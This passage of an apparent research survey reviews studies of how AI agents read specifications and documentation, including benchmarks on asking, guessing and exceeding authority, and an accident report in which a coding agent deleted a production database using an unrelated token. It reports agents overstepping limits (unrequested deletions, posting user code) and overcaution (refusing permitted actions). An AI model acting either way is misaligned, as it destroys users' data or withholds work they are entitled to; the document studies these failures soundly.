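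The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. Courts use established principles to interpret statutes, so the first remedy was to give all five judges the same principle. The researchers wrote 12 principles, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that considers the purpose, and tested them on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no principle. Many of the principles reduced disagreement about the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

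Without a principle, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though most read a few rules narrowly. In the airline case, the same model may therefore enforce the evident purpose of one rule and the exact words of another.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature or government agency might. One model served as 12 readers by being prompted with each of the 12 principles in turn, and a smaller model searched for wording that would lead the readers to the same verdict. The table shows the readers' average disagreement on the same 5,000 conversations, measured as entropy, which is zero when they all give the same verdict.

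| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
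| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and in these five cases most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. That judgment is lenient for the first three. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it clearly satisfies the new rule, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. The revision removed this disagreement by turning a duty to act into a prohibition. That may well be what the rule's writers wanted, but if they wanted a model to speak out against cruelty, the new rule, though clearer, does not require it.

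The researchers acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with the rule maker's intent. The 12 readers were also all the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, with different prompts, so models from different companies might still disagree about a rule that these readers interpreted the same way.

### Finding faults in a specification from disagreement

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement among models to find faults in model specs. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

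Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured how widely the scores spread. In a set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 led most of the models to disagree substantially.

The researchers then checked whether these requests exposed problems in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the full text. An answer failed if they found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

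| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When models give very different answers and none of them complies, the specification may leave no way to comply. Some of these cases did involve contradictions. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume that users had good intentions but also restricted dangerous information, so a model would break one of these principles whether it refused or answered a request that might have come from a legitimate researcher. When the researchers grouped requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, all five failed on 9.7% of those with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

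Even at the highest level of disagreement, then, at least one model complied about 90% of the time. Most disagreement must have had another cause, such as differences in training or a text that permits several answers. The researchers found examples where the text permitted several answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and all complied with the text, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

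The method can also miss faults that models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec includes an instruction to present perspectives from across the range of opinion. Because they all refused, there was little disagreement to draw attention to the fault. The percentages also don't apply to everyday use, because the requests were designed to make values conflict.

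The judges also had trouble applying the text. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and any two judges agreed on 68 to 77% of the answers. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted an answer that omitted both, on the grounds that everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because of the omission. The researchers checked such disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights.

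*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. When a specification has two reasonable readings, the result of any test of obedience to it depends partly on which reading the grader uses.

### Wording and intent in the laboratories' own documents

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since Zhang and colleagues tested it. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that when instructions conflict, a model should prioritize both the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. "Faithfulness to human intent" is the first of five values that organise the current version, dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions, so they can use judgment in situations the instructions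 don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, Anthropic's explanations of it, and Anthropic's broader intentions. Many of the 2023 principles that He and colleagues tested were single sentences without explanation, so a judge had much less information for interpreting them.

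Both companies therefore reject purely literal reading, but neither approach settles the airline case. An agent that respects the spirit of the airline's policy still has to decide whether the airline wanted to stop basic economy customers from changing their flights or only to make them pay for it. Worked examples of such cases would help the agent more than a general preference for intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

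## Tests of whether agents ask, guess or exceed their authority

Sometimes an agent can't learn what to do even by reading carefully, because neither the user nor the tool's author wrote it down. The agent can then ask, guess or stop. Researchers have built several tests of this choice, but in most of them the gap is in the user's request and the tool's documentation is adequate. These tests therefore measure how agents deal with missing information or permission more than how they interpret documentation.

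### Missing details

*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies requests that lack something a tool needs. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 online services, and the researchers sorted the faulty ones into four types.

| Fault in the request | Share of faulty requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | Setting an alarm without giving a time |
| Wrong information | 17.3% | A mistyped password |
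| Beyond the tools' abilities | 15.3% | A task that no available tool can do |
| More than one meaning | 11.3% | The director of "The Matrix", which has several versions |

The volunteers wrote these requests for the study and knew which service each was for. People who don't know which tool an agent will use may leave out more information.

The researchers then introduced the same faults into 200 clear requests. For each request, they wrote the question an agent should ask and the user's answer. A program gave the agent that answer if the agent's question was similar enough to the expected one. The researchers measured whether the agent asked the expected question, made the right calls and gave the right final answer. They also counted questions as redundant if they were repetitive or didn't match the expected one. A sensible question the researchers hadn't thought of therefore counted against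 the agent.

The models tested date from early 2025 or before. With a standard prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o asked the expected question for 52% of requests with missing information and 18% of those with more than one meaning. A different prompt, which told it to check before each call whether the request was complete and correct, raised these rates to 90% and 80%, but GPT-4o also asked about 0.6 to 0.7 redundant questions per task. The reasoning model o3-mini asked the expected question for 78% of requests with missing information when given this second prompt, and never asked it otherwise.

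GPT-4o asked the expected question for 90% of the requests with missing information, but made the correct calls for only 58% of them.

### Choosing a question from the documented values

A tool's schema can help an agent decide what to ask. *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for handling unclear requests by counting the values each parameter could still take.

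Suppose a user writes "Cancel my subscription." The tool has a "mode" parameter, which can be "pause" or "permanent", and a "reason" parameter, which can be "price", "moving" or "other". This allows six calls. The method treats them as equally likely, so any guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. Like Dong and colleagues' method, it scores a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the decision, measured here by the increase in that chance.

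| Question | Calls left after the answer | Chance of the best call | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or permanent? | 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| What is the reason? | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The agent asks for the reason first, because the answer rules out more calls. It then asks about the mode, which raises the chance from 1/2 to 1. The method subtracts a penalty for asking about the same parameter again, and the agent makes its best call when no remaining question is worth asking.

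Suri and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with GPT-4o as one of the models. On ambiguous requests, an agent using the method got 59.7% of the calls right and asked 1.4 questions per task. An agent that saw the same schemas but chose its questions without the formula got 55.7% right and asked 2.6 questions per task. The agent using the method still asked roughly one question per task when the request contained everything it needed.

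The subscription example also shows a weakness in the method, which treats every wrong call as equally bad. A user would mind a permanent cancellation far more than a wrong reason, but an agent that could ask only one question would ask about the reason.

The method also relies on good documentation. It treats any value the model has filled in as certain, so an agent that reads "Priority level." and sends 1 for the highest priority would have no reason to ask. If a description gives only one example of an accepted value, as the people-search service's department field did, the agent has no list of values to count.

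### Unclear targets

A wrong guess matters more when an agent works on systems that other people are using. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a software release. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 32 versions of each request, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The tools and the simulated system stay the same, so only the request is unclear.

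The agents ran without human approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Agent and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
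| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without asking anything. DeepSeek-v4 got the most tasks right and also overstepped the most, because it nearly always acted.

How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. When the request named the target exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing else 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several things fit that description, that rate fell to 8.6%. Agents also asked more often as the target became less clear.

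Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would have been contained (65.5%). If checking is worth more when the stakes are higher, they should have acted much less often when the risk was wider. However, the researchers changed only the wording of the request, and the agents may have missed or discounted the change. Ji and colleagues suggest another explanation, that danger alone gives an agent nothing specific to ask about, unlike an unclear target.

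The software around the model also affects whether it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The researchers think this may be because Codex gives the model a dedicated way to ask the user.

### Unstated limits

A request can state the task clearly without saying what the agent may do while doing it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, some project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

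The researchers ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios, with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how often it took a forbidden action.

| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These agents mostly kept to written limits, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. For GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where other features also varied.

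As in UnderSpecBench, the surrounding software made a large difference to how often agents overstepped. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Some of these rates are probably a little high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

Office work and personal errands raise the same problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark built from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. The researchers turned each case into a task and created 242 variations. For every task, they listed the actions the user hadn't authorised, left the agent able to take them, and made sure it could finish without them. In one run, a user asked an agent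 to diagnose an error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted the user's code on the forum.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent programs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates for individual configurations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. The rate was about the same in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%). Setting the models to reason more made no overall difference (19.1%, compared with 19.3%).

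In this benchmark, the confusion can come from a vague request, an expired instruction in the agent's memory, or documentation that no longer matches the software. The 19.2% combines all of these with deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, so it doesn't measure how agents handle bad documentation. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents astray more often than malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%).

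Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they contacted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may not explain the difference, because agents may ask more often in easier cases. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the unauthorised action, too late to prevent it.

### Seeing the gap and going ahead

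An agent that guesses may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. Both can produce the same tool call, but they need different fixes. Telling the agent what to look for helps if it didn't notice. If it did, it needs a rule that requires it to stop or a program that blocks the call.

The prompt got o3-mini to ask questions, which suggests that the model had not been looking for gaps before. By contrast, one agent in Xu and colleagues' tests noted that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, so it had clearly seen the conflict. Most runs don't include a statement showing that the agent noticed a problem.

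*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares what models say they would do with what they do. Each scenario has a request, some context and a proposed action. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the 156 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing the proposed action. The gap is again in the request, which doesn't settle whether the agent has permission.

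| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

All ten models in the study chose to ask for permission less often when acting than when judging. The two tests differed in more than one way, so this gap doesn't show that the models knew they needed permission and acted anyway. The judging prompt listed asking for permission among the answers, while the acting prompt never mentioned permission. A model may have thought of asking only when the prompt brought it up. Similarly, models in an earlier experiment recognised incompatible roles when asked directly but often didn't mention the conflict while working. An acting model could also choose a milder action that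 needed no permission.

Evidence from inside models makes a stronger case that some recognise a problem and act anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined three open-weight models that could correctly judge an action unsafe and still prefer to take it. As the models chose what to do, their internal activity still contained the information needed to predict that the action was unsafe. Changing that activity could reliably push a model's stated judgement towards blocking the action, but it shifted the model's preference for acting much less than changes aimed directly at the choice of action did. The information therefore had only a weak influence on what the models chose. The experiments concerned unsafe actions, so the result may not apply to ambiguous parameters.

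A clear rule seems to close much of the gap. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, three of the models Pochampally tested scored 97.3% to 100%. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask. The few errors were all unnecessary questions.

### The cost of stopping too often

An agent could avoid overstepping by asking about everything, so DelegationBench also counts unnecessary stops. The majority opinion of three computer science students determines which stops are unnecessary.

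| Model | Acted when the students would have stopped | Stopped when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

Every model declined to take at least 19% of the actions that the students would have taken. Models and students differed most when the user hadn't asked for the action. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to review a calendar and report conflicts, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Models almost always declined to act in the 12 cases like this, but the students would have acted in 8 of them.

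Zhang and colleagues would probably think the models were right. They describe an agent that was supposed to suggest emails to archive but archived some itself, and they treat this as a violation even though nothing important was lost. Three students' judgments can't establish what users in general want, and the students often disagreed, so some of the mistakes counted here may be as defensible as the basic economy upgrade.

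Pochampally also summarises two studies in which models held back authorised work. AgentBoundary found that models often refused permitted actions that looked risky. SteerBench-Work found that models judging a proposed action blocked authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. Since models are more cautious when judging than when acting, SteerBench-Work may overstate how often agents hold back authorised work when they carry out tasks themselves.

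Stopping to ask is also more useful when the user can easily answer. When Pochampally replied to the agents' questions with a plain approval, the agents took the action after 117 of the 120 simple permission questions. They did so after only a third of the questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't tell an agent when to act.

An agent that always stopped would fail half of the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain*. In 166 of its 263 pairs, the reason to stop is visible before the agent calls any tool. In the other 97, it appears only while the agent is using the tools, so checking the request and the documentation at the start would miss it.

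### Why the rates can't be compared

The overstepping rates from these benchmarks can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Ji and colleagues report in their summary that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is also over all runs.

The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to Qu and colleagues' benchmark, used scenarios designed to draw out overstepping and found it in 19.51% of runs, compared with an average of 10.8% in the original benchmark. The two studies also tested different sets of models, so the scenarios may not explain the whole difference.

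Benchmarks also define overstepping differently. UnderSpecBench counts an unnecessarily broad command as overstepping even if it hits the right target, while AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorised actions on its list. The phrasing of a question can also change the result. When Pochampally put the same decisions to models in five equivalent formats, one model's rate of choosing to act shifted by 52.5 percentage points.

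None of these figures measures the rate in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one, but they built every task from a case in which an agent had already done so. Everyday tasks probably contain fewer situations that lead agents to overstep.

Users' reports can't supply the missing rate either. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect, such as by exceeding its authority. People post about what strikes them, and the researchers warn that the posts don't show how common such failures are. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so users may be least likely to report the worst cases.

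## Observation of coding agents reading documentation

In most experiments, researchers give the agent the text they want to test, but in ordinary work the agent chooses which files to open. A manual can't help an agent that doesn't open it. Records of real coding sessions show which kinds of documentation agents consult and how often.

### What agents opened

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, that developers had contributed to a public collection. A program turned the transcripts into 94,813 events, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test. Of these events, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documentation, and 43% of the sessions had no such events.

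| Type of document | Share of all documentation events | Share of reads and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Configuration | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| READMEs | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Instruction files and working notes, such as plans and logs that agents write for themselves, made up 60.5% of the events. Almost half of the events were writes. Among reads and searches alone, instruction files and working notes made up 57.4%, or about 50% after Gao and Chen adjusted for having oversampled the less common agents. Agents consulted API references only 37 times.

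In a second dataset of 33,097 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) opened by agents, 41.5% changed documentation. When a pull request changed code and documentation in separate steps, the code came first 82.5% of the time, so agents seem to write documentation mainly to record what they have already built. The dataset doesn't show what they read beforehand.

### Why agents opened it

Agents interacted with documentation on their own initiative, or because their current work called for it, in 70.2% of cases. Another 20.4% of interactions followed a user's instruction, and 7.5% followed a failure. Among reads and searches, 62.5% were self-initiated and 9.7% followed a failure. The program checked only the four preceding events for a cause, so it probably counted some delayed responses to users or errors as the agent's own initiative.

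Agents rarely turned to documentation when something went wrong. Across 2,034 failures, their first move was to read code in 31.0% of cases, to retry the same action in 19.9%, and to read documentation in 5.4%. In the Experience Rot tests, agents stopped looking things up after they succeeded, and these sessions suggest that they often don't return to the documentation after a failure either.

### What agents did next

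To find out whether reading leads to action, Gao and Chen calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = chance of an action within three events of a consultation / chance of that action within three events of any other event

A lift of 1 means that the action is equally common soon after consultations and soon after other events. Agents edited code soon after 23.2% of consultations and 22.1% of other events, a lift of 1.05. The brackets below contain 95% confidence intervals.

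| Action | After consultation | After other events | Lift | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | 23.2% | 22.1% | 1.05 (0.86–1.27) | 1.33 (1.09–1.62) |
| Create documentation | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.67 (1.14–2.31) | 1.41 (0.98–2.02) |
| Run a test | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.23 (0.08–0.45) | 0.39 (0.25–0.60) |
| Build the software | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.15 (0.02–0.33) | 0.25 (0.14–0.44) |

Lift can mislead if agents mostly read at times when they would seldom edit code anyway. The last column therefore comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the stage of work, position in the session, session length and agent type. The model compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For code editing, the odds are 0.232/0.768 = 0.30 after a consultation and 0.221/0.779 = 0.28 otherwise, a ratio of about 1.06. The adjustment raises the ratio to 1.33, which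 would turn a 22% chance of an edit into about 27%.

The unadjusted figure shows no clear link between reading and editing, while the adjusted figure shows a modest one. Which is closer to the truth depends on how well the model accounts for the stage of the work, and the stages are crude. For example, the program treats a session as debugging from the first failure until a test or build passes, which put 54.4% of documentation events in that stage. It also defines the stages using the agent's edits and tests, which are among the actions the model is meant to explain. Gao and Chen therefore leave the question open, and even a firm link wouldn't show that the agent had used what it read.

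In both analyses, agents tested less often after consulting documentation, but this doesn't mean that reading discourages testing. Agents often read several documents in a row and normally have to change some code before there is anything to test, so three events may be too few to capture the next test.

Gao and Chen saw no agent explicitly check its code against a document. However, the tool calls they analysed would not show a comparison that an agent made in its reasoning.

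### What the record leaves out

The study covers only files in the project and a few calls to documentation tools. It misses websites, source code comments and what the model remembers from training. Many API references are on websites, so the 1.3% figure probably understates how much agents use them.

The record also omits files that the agent's software loads automatically at the start of a session. Instruction files usually reach the model this way, so the counts understate how often agents see them. Tool definitions also go straight into the context, and the study can't measure how much a model attends to them.

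Fixed rules classified the documents with recognisable names and locations, and a language model labelled 500 others. No person checked these classifications. The share for working notes depends heavily on the model's labels and is the least certain of the main figures.

### Rules that agents never opened

If researchers already know a project's rules, they can see what an agent misses by not opening a file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from 49 open-source projects. Each project had a rule about AI contributions, such as a ban, a duty to disclose AI use, or a list of checks to run. The agents had to fix each issue and prepare a pull request, without being told to look for rules.

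In the 347 runs where the relevant rule wasn't in an automatically loaded file, the agents opened the file containing it 12 times (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened that file.

The researchers then quoted the rule in AGENTS.md, so that it loaded automatically. The table shows compliance before and after.

| Model | Disclosed AI use | Ran a required check | Refused banned work |
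|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% | 0% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% | 0% → 0% |

For three of the models, not having seen the rule explains much of the failure to disclose but little of the failure to run checks, which hardly changed when they were shown the rule. Compliance isn't good evidence that an agent read the rule, because coding agents normally run tests anyway. GPT-5.5 ran a required check in 23 of 25 unaided runs, but all four agents together opened the relevant file only 12 times, so GPT-5.5 must have complied at least 11 times without opening it.

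The refusals are harder to judge. The user had asked for a contribution, and the agents prepared one without submitting it. An agent could defensibly write the fix and warn the user that the project bans AI contributions, but only declining earned credit on the benchmark. When Yang and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken, compliance with required checks rose to at least 90% for every model, but no model withdrew banned work more than 23% of the time.

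Mentioning a document in an instruction file may not be enough to get an agent to open it. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls a bare mention a "blind reference" and recommends explaining what the document contains and when to use it. It quotes a practitioner's warning that Claude will often ignore a file path if the instructions don't say why to read the file.

### What instruction files contain

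*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands. The most common subjects for rules were code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. The ranking of subjects is approximate because a language model labelled the statements and agreed with a human reviewer on only about half of the subjects.

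The model found no stated reason for 74% of the instructions. When an instruction gives no reason, an agent that meets a case the author didn't foresee has to guess the instruction's purpose from its wording.

Rules also differ between projects. Among projects with rules on commit messages (the notes attached to each change), 7.5% prohibit crediting the AI, while others require it. An agent that carries a habit from one project to another can therefore break the second project's rules.

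### How instruction files go stale

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) used an existing documentation checker to look for references to functions, files and other items that had since disappeared from the code. The checker flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of 356 projects, but only 1.27% of all the references it could verify. The share of projects is much higher because each project has about 50 verifiable references on average, and a single flagged reference is enough to count the project. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 64% were out of date.

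*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When a change to the code made a correct mention false, developers or their agents fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit. The unfixed mentions had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The study had followed most mentions for less than two months, so the error rate may be higher in older files.

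Estimates of how often people update these files vary. Xu and Wu cite a study of company projects in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first commit, whereas Zarzycki found that 81.8% of popular open-source projects had edited theirs. Editing doesn't necessarily remove old text. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 files, found that they grow through small additions and that deletions are negligible. In OpenAI's project for its Codex agent, an instruction file contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that somebody had already deleted.

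Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate than file locations. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written. One file prohibited a software library in business code that already imported it in 107 places. Several of these rules described a change that the team was still making, though most files didn't mention this. In those projects, an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence giving existing code precedence would follow the code that the team was trying to change.

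### Whether instruction files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. The tests used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files increased costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

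The files did affect what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests when they had a file. This is another reason not to conclude from Gao and Chen's figures that documentation discourages testing. But overviews of the project didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner, and GPT-5.1 mini wasted steps searching for and rereading instruction files that were already in its context.

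An overview mostly repeats what an agent can learn from the code, and Arman and Molybog also found that such descriptions add little. The benchmark may miss other benefits because it counts a task as solved when the tests pass. For example, a file that gets an agent to follow the team's naming conventions could be useful without changing the score.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a more favourable result on efficiency. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the median output was 16.6% shorter, but the median amount of text processed in total was about the same. They didn't test whether the code was correct.

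*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes these two studies as reaching opposite conclusions, and reports that model-written files reduced success in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. But the drops in the current version of that study were small enough to be chance. The two studies do disagree about effort, which may be due to the choice of tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and selected files that covered conventions, project structure and purpose.

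A later study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the experiment would have had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents had made programming or design mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

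The file for a project called opshin warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and this did change how one agent worked. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in 23% less time. The result comes from a handful of tasks in one project, and Codex showed no similar saving. The mixed results could be because an agent can find a folder by looking, without a project overview, but without a warning it learns that tests take 20 minutes only by waiting for them.

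## Reports of accidents involving misread tools

Records of ordinary coding sessions contain few disasters, so evidence about the worst outcomes comes mostly from accident reports by the people affected, their suppliers or journalists. An agent may do damage because nobody documented how a tool behaves, or the documentation is unclear or false. It may also fail to open good documentation, misread it, or understand it and go ahead anyway. These causes call for different remedies, but published reports rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause with confidence.

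### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that those companies relied on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

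1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
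4. It sent Railway's API a single "volumeDelete" call, and the API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

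Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that three months of records were permanently lost, but this turned out to be wrong. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### What Railway's documentation contained

Another customer's mistake helps show what the agent could have read. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer called antjanlaban describes using the same call on April 13 to remove one of two conflicting volumes. The customer removed the wrong one, which held production data.

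A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and quoted the warning in the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Railway's guide to volumes described a 48-hour period for undoing a deletion, but the employee explained that this applied only to deletions through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. The employee treated immediate deletion as the API's current behaviour, so the reply must date from before Railway changed the API in response to the PocketOS accident. So the warning was almost certainly in place when the agent made its call.

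| What the agent needed to know | What Railway's documentation told readers |
|---|---|
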